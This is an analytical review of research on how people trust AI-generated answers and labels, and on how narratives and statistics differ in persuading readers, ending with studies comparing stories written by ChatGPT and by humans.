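Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may not have caused the difference, because participants chose which answers to check and may have chosen the ones they already doubted. The paper describes the result as a decrease in trust when participants checked, which makes it sound as if looking at the sources lowered trust. For example, a reader might normally rate answers 8 but find one in ten odd and rate those 6. If she checks only the odd ones and learns nothing that changes her mind,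 checked answers will average 6 and unchecked ones 8, although checking has had no effect.

The theory behind the experiment, which comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, predicts this. She described trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone, so a person who doubts an answer should be more inclined to check it. The people who checked were also more often men, liberals and city dwellers than those who didn't.

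Some of the drop could still come from what people found. Answers with random citations that a reader had checked averaged 7.55, no better than answers with no citations. Irrelevant sources may have cancelled the benefit of having citations, or readers may have checked answers they already distrusted. If finding an irrelevant source had alarmed people, they might have trusted the chatbot's later answers less, but their trust did not noticeably fall.

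The number of citations offers a slightly better test because it was assigned at random. Of the people shown five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those shown one, yet the two groups trusted the answers equally. But people checked so few answers that even a large drop in trust after each check would barely have changed the averages. A proper test would have readers open the sources for a randomly chosen set of answers and not for the rest.

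### Layout and other features of the page

Page layout may have little effect by itself. In an early experiment, reported in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) gave 606 people four short reference texts, about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Each person saw all four in a single layout, which was either an imitation of ChatGPT, an imitation of Wikipedia or plain text. Whatever the layout, two of the texts came from Wikipedia and two from ChatGPT.

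The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three layouts, and competence ratings were nearly the same across them. People found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's and read them faster, but considered them no more competent or trustworthy.

Huschens and colleagues infer that people do not doubt a text even when they know it comes from ChatGPT. However, a layout only suggests who wrote a text, and participants may not have made the connection. The texts were also uncontroversial and free of major errors, so ratings were near the top of the scale and readers had little reason to look for reassurance. A familiar layout might matter more when a claim is doubtful or when readers see two layouts side by side.

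Features that seem to carry information about a particular answer have clearer effects. Li and Aral added a line stating what share of users had found the answer helpful. They chose the number at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others, and people trusted the answers with low numbers less. For another group, they marked passages in orange where the model's confidence was low and in green where it was high. Orange marks alone reduced trust, and so did a mixture of orange and green. Perhaps any sign that a machine's confidence varies reminds people that it can be wrong.

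A standard note from Google about how its AI search works did not change trust on average, but it made people who had never used generative AI more trusting. The note listed the technology's pros and cons, with an explanation that high-quality web results reduce errors. It applied equally to every answer, so it could not help people decide which ones to believe.

### Why studies of AI labels disagree

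China and the European Union have introduced rules requiring labels on some AI-generated content, partly to make readers more careful. *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang) reviews experiments in which such labels lowered ratings of news, vaccine messages and medical advice. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labels made no detectable difference to how far a message changed people's opinions.

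Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as importing cheaper medicines or paying college athletes. They told one group that an "expert AI model" had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell a third group who the author was. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it.

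No comparison group read something irrelevant, so some of the 9.74-point shift may have happened anyway. This does not affect the comparison between labels, because all three groups answered the same questions twice. Gallegos and colleagues estimate that the message moved people 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label could therefore have removed up to about a sixth of the shift, but probably not more. The shift was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, which could also be due to chance.

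Labels may change what people think of a message but not how it influences them, which would reconcile the results. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) gives this some support. In the experiment, 1,502 Americans saw the same advice attributed to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice was about either diet and cholesterol or chest discomfort. Credibility averaged 3.53 out of 5 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. When asked whether the patient should follow the advice, on a scale of 1 to 4, people gave averages of 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22. The gap between human and machine was 8% to 10% of the length of the scale for credibility, but only about 5% for following the advice.

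The difference between ratings and persuasion cannot be the whole explanation. Gallegos and colleagues also asked people how accurate the message was and whether they would share it, and the labels did not detectably change those answers either. If labels always lowered credibility, they should have lowered the accuracy ratings even without changing opinions.

The choice of comparison probably matters too. Landrum and colleagues had no group that saw unlabelled advice, so their result may reflect the high standing of nurses as much as any distrust of AI. They also excluded everyone who could not name the source of the advice. In ordinary life, some people would overlook the label, and it could hardly influence them. In the policy experiment, 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, and others were unsure. This matters for the comparison because an AI label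 can have little effect on people who already suspect that an AI wrote the message.

Li and Aral compared how people responded to the same text when it was described as AI search results and as traditional search results. People were less willing to share the AI version and rated it as less credible. The credibility result is less secure because its statistical significance changed when Li and Aral tested it with a different method.

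The wording of the label may matter just as much. Gallegos and colleagues used "Expert AI model", which is almost a recommendation, on messages full of evidence. They suggest that a label might do more harm to a message built on personal stories. Lin and Zhang used a much less flattering label, which appeared in red at the top of a post and read, in translation, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

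Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease, four true and four false, in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Each post carried an AI label for some of the 433 Chinese participants but not for others. On a scale of 1 to 5, the label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points, and the published coefficients imply that it raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7. Lin and Zhang had expected the label to make participants more sceptical of the false posts and more confident in the true ones.

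Lin and Zhang propose that readers think of machines as objective but cold, so the AI label makes false claims seem more authoritative and true explanations less convincing. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West. Alternatively, the label may simply have made readers less sure of their first impressions. Lin and Zhang had chosen false posts that people in a pilot test rated between 1.5 and 2.5 and true posts that they rated above 3.5, so less certainty would move both kinds towards the middle of the scale, as happened. Under either explanation, these readers became worse at separating true from false, but eight posts are too few to show that labels generally have this effect.

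Sometimes a label hardly affects credibility. In *Equally Credible?*, Ptaszek and Metzger (2026) found that people rated news articles about equally credible whether the label named an AI or a human author. They rated social media posts slightly more credible when the label named a human. People's attitudes to AI made no difference, whereas in Lin and Zhang's experiment the label reduced the credibility of true posts more among people who disliked AI.

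These experiments differ in wording, comparison, topic and country, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The accuracy ratings in the policy experiment suggest that wording and comparison matter more than whether a study measures credibility or persuasion. A direct test would give the same messages several labels, include an unlabelled group, and measure both credibility and persuasion.

Readers also can't use an AI label to tell a right chatbot answer from a wrong one. Both answers about grapefruit came from chatbots, so both would carry the same label. If the label makes the woman more suspicious, she becomes more likely to reject the right answer as well as the wrong one.

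### What readers believe about authorship

Without labels, even specialists are bad at guessing whether a language model wrote a text. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested 69 people with training in machine learning on summaries of research papers in that field. Some summaries came from the papers' authors, some were written by the authors and edited by a language model, and others came entirely from the model. One group of participants had to guess which of the three types each summary was. They got 35 of 98 right, compared with about 33 expected by chance, and identified only 3 of the 33 summaries written entirely by the model.

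People who were told how each summary was produced tended to give higher trust ratings than people who had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed group rated the authors' own summaries 0.78 and the guessing group rated them 0.38. Edited summaries received 0.83 and 0.28, while those written entirely by the model received nearly equal ratings of 0.54 and 0.51. Disclosure may have reassured people that a human was involved, and guessing may also have made the other group suspicious of all the summaries. These differences are uncertain because only 36 people were informed and 33 had to guess.

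Akpinar and colleagues report that readers' beliefs about who wrote a summary influenced their ratings, whether or not the beliefs were correct, and that readers preferred summaries they thought a person had written. As with readers who check citations, the influence may also run the other way, since someone who dislikes a summary may conclude that a machine wrote it. This seems to have happened with one participant, who complained about a human author's summary, "There are no results given. The abstract feels like LLM generated."

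An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who learns the source. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) did so with 846 people, who chose between a human and a machine answer to popular questions from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Stack Overflow. People preferred the machine's answers even when they knew the source, despite the paper's title. Knowing the source multiplied the odds of choosing the human answer by about 1.1. If 40% of people who didn't know the source chose the human answer, about 43% of those who knew it would do so.

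Even that small shift is doubtful. The paper's standard errors are based on grouping participants by gender, which leaves too few groups for the method to be reliable. The machine's answers were also longer than the human ones, which may be one reason people liked them.

### Displaying the evidence for an answer

Some researchers want to tell readers how well the evidence supports a text rather than who wrote it. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel displayed beside the text. The panel listed sources and showed how many of the text's claims had support, for example "5 / 5". They wrote fabricated passages to match true ones in length, tone and apparent scholarship. One fabricated passage dated the start of silk production to the reign of an emperor of the "Hua Dynasty", which never existed.

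Eighty-one people each read three passages, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. One passage appeared as plain text, one under a "Made with AI" banner and one beside the panel. People rated how factual each passage was from 0 to 10. The table gives the average ratings and the topics they came from.

| Display | Fabricated passages | True passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) |
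| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) |

With plain text, people rated the fabricated passages slightly higher than the true one, but not significantly so (*p* = 0.43). Zhang and colleagues call this a "Fluency Trap", in which readers cannot tell truth from well-written fabrication. The experiment is too small to show that. If the three groups of participants were equal in size, there were about 27 ratings of a true passage and 54 of fabricated ones. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1.6 points in favour of the fabrications to 0.6 points in favour of the truth, so readers may have had a modest ability to tell them apart. With this many ratings, the real difference would have to be about 1.6 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

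The topics and the readers also differed. Everyone who rated a true passage in plain text read about quantum computing, while everyone who rated a fabricated one read about silk or tea. People who find quantum computing baffling may give even a correct passage a middling score. True passages scored higher with the banner than without it, contrary to the penalty that Zhang and colleagues describe, but their topics differed too, so the table cannot show whether the banner lowers scores for true passages.

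The panel produced by far the largest gap between true and fabricated passages, 4.15 points. But it was always right, because the researchers set it by hand to show strong support for true passages and none for fabricated ones. The result shows that people will believe a panel that gives them the correct verdict, but not how they would respond to one that makes mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit.

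They also built a program to calculate the support for a text automatically. It splits an answer into claims and searches the web for each one. A source counts for more if it has a good reputation and if its text closely matches the claim. The program also has the model answer the question five times and measures how often the answers contradict one another. The final score is

score = (1 − inconsistency) × tanh[(1/5) × Σ (support for each claim)<sup>1.2</sup>],

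where tanh is a function that keeps the result below 1 however much evidence accumulates.

This score had an AUC of only 0.54, barely better than chance, on 200 answers by GPT-4o mini, 41 of which a second model had labelled wrong. The web evidence alone had an AUC of 0.47 and the consistency check alone 0.60. Popular misconceptions have plenty of support on the web, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass the consistency check.

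The formula would also be little help to the woman with the simvastatin. It adds up the support for all the claims, so strong evidence for some can hide the lack of it for others. Suppose the wrong answer makes five claims, and the program finds three reputable, closely matching sources for each of four claims but none for the claim about timing. If the model gives consistent answers, the score is 0.995, compared with 0.999 if all five claims had that support. A list showing which claim had no source would help her more.

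## How a story makes a claim more believable

A story can make a claim convincing even if it cites no sources. Suppose the wrong answer about grapefruit had left out the enzyme and described Ruth, a retired teacher who drank the juice every morning for eleven years, took her simvastatin at bedtime and never had a sore muscle. Even if every word were true, her experience would tell us little about the danger, because serious muscle damage is rare enough that most people who mix the two would escape it.

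Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, define a narrative as a series of events linked by cause and effect, typically the actions and experiences of characters, and contrast it with a list of arguments. Research on why narratives persuade began with human-written stories, long before chatbots.

### Absorption and doubt

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that readers absorbed in a story are less inclined to argue with it. They called this absorption "transportation" and distinguished it from both weighing arguments and relying on cues. They also suggested that a vivid story works like first-hand experience, and that readers pick up beliefs from characters they like. Absorption could therefore change beliefs even if it didn't make readers less inclined to argue.

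The main story in these experiments, "Murder at the Mall", came from a bestselling book about how people die. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping centre. The author never argues for a policy, but the events suggest that such attacks are common and that psychiatric patients need supervision when they go out. In the first experiment, 97 students read the story, answered questions on these two subjects and rated how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed half gave answers closer to what the story implied than the less absorbed half did. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations on both subjects, although the result for psychiatric patients narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later experiment with 274 students, the differences were about 0.3 and 0.2.

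People who already feared such attacks might have found the story more absorbing. To check this, Green and Brock recorded the beliefs of 50 other students five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict absorption, and the more absorbed students changed their views on psychiatric patients more. Fifty students are too few to rule out a modest effect of earlier beliefs on absorption.

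The evidence on counterarguing comes from a second experiment, with 69 students. After reading the story, they went back and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled 10.5. This fits the theory that absorbed readers counterargue less, but a reader who finds the plot clumsy will circle more passages and be less absorbed. False notes are also different from counterarguments, because a reader can believe every sentence of the story and still object that one murder shows nothing about how common murders are. Green and Brock had tried the usual method of asking people to list their thoughts, but students wrote things like "Horrifying", which coders could not count as agreement or disagreement.

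A better test is to change how absorbed people are. In the second experiment, some students had to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old while they read. On a scale from 15 to 105, their absorption averaged 65, compared with 71 for students told only to pay attention. The groups were small enough that this difference could be due to chance, and their beliefs did not reliably differ. Several students said they got too caught up in the story to keep to the task. A fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, gave a clearer result. Reading instructions lowered absorption by about 5 points, and readers' beliefs moved away from those the story implied. Absorption therefore seems to be one cause of belief, though people with another task in mind may also have missed some of the story's implications.

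Telling readers that a story was invented did not reduce its influence on their beliefs. Some students were told that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story, but the two groups were equally absorbed and held similar beliefs afterwards. About a third of the students in the first experiment misremembered or could not say which kind of text they had read. Among those who remembered correctly, the groups differed on few beliefs, with the text more persuasive under the newspaper label on some and under the fiction label on others.

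Later research has complicated the idea that absorbed readers lose touch with what they know. Green and Appel describe a study in which the people most absorbed in a narrative also thought more about themselves and the real world. Absorbed readers may doubt a story less because it reminds them of experiences that match it. Someone whose aunt also took simvastatin without trouble would find Ruth easier to believe, while someone whose aunt ended up in hospital after taking it might stop being absorbed.

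### How jurors turn evidence into a story

People also make up their own stories to explain evidence. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, asked people from jury pools to decide on a verdict in a murder case and studied how they reasoned. Jurors arranged the testimony into a chain of causes, such as a quarrel that led to a threat and then to a fight, rather than simply adding up the points for and against. They filled the gaps with motives they supplied themselves. Those who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same testimony. Pennington and Hastie proposed a "story model" in which a juror constructs a story, learns which verdicts are available, and picks the one that best matches the story.

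People may invent stories about the evidence after making a decision, to justify it. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes a 1988 experiment in which people reached a verdict and Pennington and Hastie then gave them an unexpected memory test. People remembered the evidence differently depending on their verdict. This suggests that they organised the evidence into a story before deciding, but the verdict could have shaped the memory instead.

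Pennington and Hastie then changed only the order of the evidence. They presented one side's evidence in chronological order and the other side's in the order witnesses had testified at the original trial, which jumped back and forth in time. When the prosecution's evidence was chronological, 78% of people voted to convict, compared with 31% when the defence's was. Chronological evidence is also easier to follow, so processing fluency could explain part of the difference.

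In experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easily people could construct a story. Verdicts changed even though people remembered the evidence equally well. People who gave one judgement at the end reasoned as the story model predicts, but those who gave a judgement after each block of evidence came closer to adding up the items one by one. A reader who stops to assess each claim may therefore be less influenced by how well the claims fit together.

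*Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), a commentary on trial advocacy, describes experiments from 2020 in which hearing some evidence first did not make people build their story around it and reach a verdict to match. The experiments did not support the conclusion, which trial lawyers sometimes draw from earlier research on stories, that whoever tells a story first will win. The finding does not contradict Pennington and Hastie, who varied whether evidence followed the order of events, not which side spoke first.

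According to the story model, jurors trust a story more if it accounts for more of the evidence, if it is consistent, plausible and complete, and if no other story explains the evidence as well. Completeness can mislead them, because adding a missing motive makes a story more satisfying but less likely to be entirely true.

### Detail that makes an event seem likelier

Two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

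P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A).

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% of students chose the second. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

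In a 1982 experiment that was closer to storytelling, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, and they rated the narrower event more than three times as likely.

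Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well an outcome fits a description or follows from a cause, and mistake this for how likely it is. Critics reply that someone who sees both options about Linda may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and that in everyday speech "probable" can mean "plausible". These objections are weaker for the forecasters, who each saw only one version and gave a numerical estimate. But the first group's estimate may have been too low because they did not think of an invasion. If so, the added detail made the second group consider a real danger, even if they then overrated it.

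Asking for counts instead of percentages makes the error less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the questions asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did so.

The error matters more in longer stories. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, although no single step looks doubtful.

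Detail can still be a good reason to believe someone, because a person who was present can usually describe more than a person who is guessing. Detail may therefore show that a witness knows what happened, even though the exact events were unlikely beforehand. But this works only while detail is harder to invent than to remember, and a language model can produce invented detail very easily, just as it can produce polished prose.

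### Choosing the story after seeing the facts

The economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam developed a mathematical model of how people come to accept a story that accounts for the evidence. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), *Using Models to Persuade*, a persuader cannot change the facts and can only offer a way to interpret them. The listener adopts the new interpretation if it makes the known facts at least as probable as the interpretation she already holds:

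P(facts | new interpretation) ≥ P(facts | current interpretation).

She then draws the correct conclusions from whichever interpretation she has chosen. Any mistake comes from the choice itself.

One of their examples is an investor who has to decide whether to back a founder's next company. In a slightly longer version of it, her first five companies failed and the next three succeeded. The investor assumes that she has always had the same chance of success, θ, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The probability of this exact sequence is then

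∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − θ)<sup>5</sup> θ<sup>3</sup> dθ = (5! × 3!)/9! = 1/504.

The result is small mainly because a constant success rate cannot explain why the successes came last. Under the investor's assumption, the probability of three successes in eight attempts is 1/9, and all 56 possible orders are equally likely, so the probability of this exact sequence is 1/9 × 1/56 = 1/504. He estimates the next company's chance of success as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), or 4/10 = 0.4.

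The founder now tells him that she changed after the fifth failure. On this account she had one unknown rate before the change and another after it, so the probability of the sequence is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − θ)<sup>5</sup> dθ × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> θ<sup>3</sup> dθ = 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24.

This explanation fits the facts 21 times better, so the investor adopts it. He now counts only the last three companies, which doubles his estimate to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

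However, the founder chose her turning point after seeing the results. If the successes had begun with her fourth company, she would have said she changed after the third. The table compares each of the seven possible turning points with a constant rate.

| Change after company | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit relative to a constant rate | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
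| Chance that the next company succeeds | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The idea that she changed at some unspecified point should be scored by the average of these fits, 5.1. Most of the 21-fold advantage came from picking the best turning point in hindsight.

A fit of 5.1 still favours a change, but the investor should also consider how often founders change so abruptly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener ignores this because she judges interpretations only by how well they fit. If one founder in ten changes like this, the odds that this one did are 1/9 × 5.1 = 0.57, a probability of about 36%. Averaging over all the possibilities, the investor should put the next company's chance of success at about 0.52, well below 0.8.

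A persuader cannot make people believe anything at all, though. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a broker selling an investment fund that had high returns last year. The customer thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns and a bad one has a 25% chance. On these beliefs, the probability of high returns was 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35, and after seeing them he thinks there is a 43% chance that the fund is good.

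If the broker claims that only good funds ever have high returns, the customer will reject the claim, because high returns would then have had a probability of only 20%. The most favourable interpretation he will accept gives them a probability of 35% and leaves him 57% sure that the fund is good (0.20/0.35). In general, no interpretation can raise his belief above

prior belief / P(facts | current interpretation).

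The limit is strict when the listener's current view already explains the facts well, but it almost disappears when that view explains them badly, as with the founder and her 1/504. Extra data can therefore make a listener easier to mislead, because a long random record is hard to explain and has more points where someone could claim that something changed.

In the model, listeners ignore the persuader's motives, make no allowance for how many stories the persuader could have told, and cannot think up interpretations of their own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold when listeners are more sceptical or average over interpretations. Experimental evidence supports the central assumption about fit. In Barron and Fries's *Narrative Persuasion*, advisers offered investors explanations of financial data, and investors were more easily persuaded by explanations that fitted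 the data well. These "narratives" were interpretations of numbers and did not need characters or a plot.

### Remembering stories and forgetting statistics

Readers often act on an answer days after reading it, when they have forgotten part of it. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) tested how this forgetting affects stories and statistics. They told people about three imaginary products, each with good and bad reviews. For one product, people saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they learned whether one randomly chosen review was positive or negative and read a few sentences about the reviewer's experience. One reviewer, Justin, had eaten stale fish at a restaurant with a rude waiter. For the third product, they learned nothing more.

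People then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive, and did so again a day later. They could win $30 for accurate answers. The correct starting estimate was 50%. The table shows how far the new information moved people's estimates from 50%, for the 985 who completed both parts.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift straight away (points) | 20.6 | 18.3 |
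| Shift a day later (points) | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Remembered the type of information and whether it was good or bad | 27% | 61% |

At first, people responded sensibly to both the story and the statistic. By the formula used for the founder's next company, one bad review justifies as large a change in belief as 4 good reviews out of 13, because (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) and (4 + 1)/(13 + 2) both equal 1/3. By the next day, the statistic had lost 73% of its influence and the story had lost about a third, so someone who had read both would be relying mostly on Justin's story.

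Emotion does not seem to be the main reason people remember stories better than statistics. They remembered 49% of stories with neutral details, compared with 27% of statistics. Graeber and colleagues think that statistics are easy to confuse with one another, while a detail such as stale fish is tied to one restaurant. The gap between stories and statistics grew as they increased the number of products from one to three and then to six, which supports this explanation. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they read a statistic also helped them remember it. Among people who remembered correctly what they had read, statistics kept about as much of their influence as stories did.

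Stories can also influence people who know they should ignore them. In Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), *Learning From False Stories*, 1,500 people each estimated the share of analysts who rated four imaginary companies positively. They saw one analyst's verdict on each company, alone for two companies and with a paragraph of praise or criticism for the other two. They then learned that one verdict of each kind was really about some other company, so their estimates in those two cases should have returned to 50%. The estimates remained 1.3 points off after a bare verdict and 4.2 points off after a verdict with a paragraph. The difference was about the same when people knew in advance that the information was irrelevant. People were also more confident in their estimates when the verdict came with a paragraph.

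These paragraphs, which Musolff and colleagues call stories, describe no events. One praises the "exceptional caliber" of a company's leadership, much as a chatbot might. More neutral paragraphs had no reliable extra effect, so the praise or criticism seems to matter more than the added text. A shift of 3 points is small, but the passages were short, generic and about fictional companies.

Ecker and colleagues (2020) found that corrections in story form worked no better than plain ones, even when they tested people after a delay. This is surprising if people remember stories better, but a plain correction may already be distinctive enough to remember, unlike one review statistic among several.

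### Stories compared with statistics

*Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pools experiments on whether people who read, heard or watched a story moved towards its message. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) pools experiments on whether stories or statistics persuade people more.

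| Outcome | Effect of a story, as a correlation (Braddock and Dillard) | More persuasive form (Zebregs and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | Statistics |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | Statistics |
| Intentions | 0.17 | Stories |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | Not compared |

A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between people who encountered the story and those who did not. The figure for behaviour is the largest but the least certain, because it comes from only five studies with 978 people. Braddock and Dillard's results show that stories persuade, but not that they persuade more than statistics do.

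Zebregs and colleagues suggest that statistics are better suited to changing beliefs, and stories to changing intentions. A belief such as "this drug often causes muscle pain" is about how common something is, so a statistic bears on it directly. An intention to stop drinking grapefruit juice depends more on how the reader feels about the danger, which a frightening case can change. This fits the finding in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling and colleagues, 2020) that statistics were more persuasive overall, but anecdotes were more persuasive when emotions ran high, as with severe threats or people's own health. An anecdote should therefore have the most influence in situations like that of a patient asking about her medicine.

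The comparison also depends on the material. A dull story about a stranger may not absorb readers, and a statistic based on thirteen reviews is weaker evidence than one based on thirteen thousand. Shen and colleagues (2015) found only a small average advantage for stories over other health messages, a correlation of 0.06, and no reliable advantage for stories in print. Timing matters too. In the experiment by Graeber and colleagues, statistics were slightly ahead at first but stories were far ahead a day later, so a researcher who asked only once could have concluded that either was more effective.

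*(Un-)scientifically Spun* (Banerjee and Momsen, 2025) is one of the few experiments to measure beliefs and behaviour in the same people, in this case 2,346 Americans. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how harmful current levels of carbon dioxide are for the environment, read a short passage, and then rated the harm again. The passages described the damage from carbon dioxide, described its benefits to plants, or left the question open. ChatGPT wrote the passages, which Banerjee and Momsen call narratives although they have no characters or plot. The experiment therefore shows more about the effect of selecting facts than about the effect of telling a story.

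Passages about damage raised concern by 5.9 points, and passages about benefits lowered it by 18.5. Inconclusive passages hardly changed it. Each passage had a scientific version and a chatty version, and one of the chatty versions began, "CO2 is like plant food, ya know?" The chatty passages about benefits lowered concern by 20.5 points and the scientific ones by 16.5, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). There was no control group that answered the question twice without reading a passage in between, and some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

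People could then do the tedious work of searching up to ten pages of numbers for particular digits. Each page they solved earned a possible donation to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. People who had read about damage and people who had read about benefits both attempted 6.1 pages on average, although their beliefs had moved about 24 points apart.

Banerjee and Momsen conclude that changing behaviour is difficult even when beliefs change, but their experiment could easily have missed a change in behaviour as large as the change in belief would normally produce. Participants' initial concern about carbon dioxide was only weakly related to this kind of effort. According to their statistical model, someone whose initial concern was 24 points higher attempted only about 0.2 more pages. With groups of this size, the comparison has a margin of error of about 0.4 pages in either direction.

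## What happens when a language model tells the story

A language model can invent Ruth and her eleven years of juice and simvastatin as quickly as it can explain the gut enzyme. This makes models more persuasive only if readers respond to a machine's stories roughly as they do to human ones, and if those stories persuade better than the facts the model could have given instead.

### Machine-written and human stories

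Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, ran three experiments with human-written stories from earlier social science research. They gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4) descriptions and materials from the original studies and had it write its own version of each story. They labelled half the stories as AI-written and half as human-written, regardless of the true author. Readers then reported how absorbed they had been in the story and how much they had mentally argued with it.

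The abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality* reprints, gives the results for each experiment.

| Experiment | Absorption in ChatGPT's story, compared with the human one | Counterarguing, compared with the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar | Lower |
| 2 | Lower | Similar |
| 3 | Similar | Lower |

ChatGPT's stories were also often as persuasive as the human ones. Popular accounts make the human stories sound better than these results suggest. Chu and Liu write in *Your next favorite story won't be written by AI* that the roughly 2,000 participants generally found human stories more absorbing, and University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) repeats the claim. The table supports that claim for one of the three experiments, though the results described as "similar" may include differences too small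 for the other two to detect.

The results do not fit well with the theory that absorption persuades people by stopping them from arguing. Readers argued less with ChatGPT's stories without being more absorbed in them, and in the experiment where they were less absorbed, they did not argue more. Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's command of language and logical coherence make its stories seem true to life. They found that its sentences and paragraphs were longer than the human writers' and its ideas more tightly linked, while the human writing was more varied in style. Readers may have objected less because each event followed plausibly from the last, and perhaps also because a bland story gave them less to object to.

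Each experiment compared one human story with one machine version, so a clumsy scene in either could have decided the result. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using 200 stories. The researchers gave 100 German students 50 minutes each, on computers without internet access, to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set topic, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model, wrote stories on the same 100 topics. Then 380 other people each read one story, and the researchers did not mention AI to them until the end.

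Readers found the students' stories slightly more absorbing, rating them 4.90 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.65 for ChatGPT's. The difference is 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.41, so it is barely statistically significant. Readers found both sets equally enjoyable, original and thought-provoking, and were equally likely to attribute either set to a professional writer.

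Appel and colleagues traced the difference in absorption to pronouns. Words such as "I", "you" and "she" made up 11.4% of the students' text and 8.9% of ChatGPT's. The gap was widest for the first person, at 2.8% against 0.2%, probably because some students had a character narrate the story and ChatGPT hardly ever did. In their statistical model, pronouns account for 0.18 of the 0.25-point difference in absorption. But nobody tested this by changing only the pronouns in a story. A first-person story also tends to reveal more of what its narrator thinks and feels, which may be what absorbs people. The students' stories were also longer, averaging 406 words against 318, but length did not explain the difference in absorption in the same analysis.

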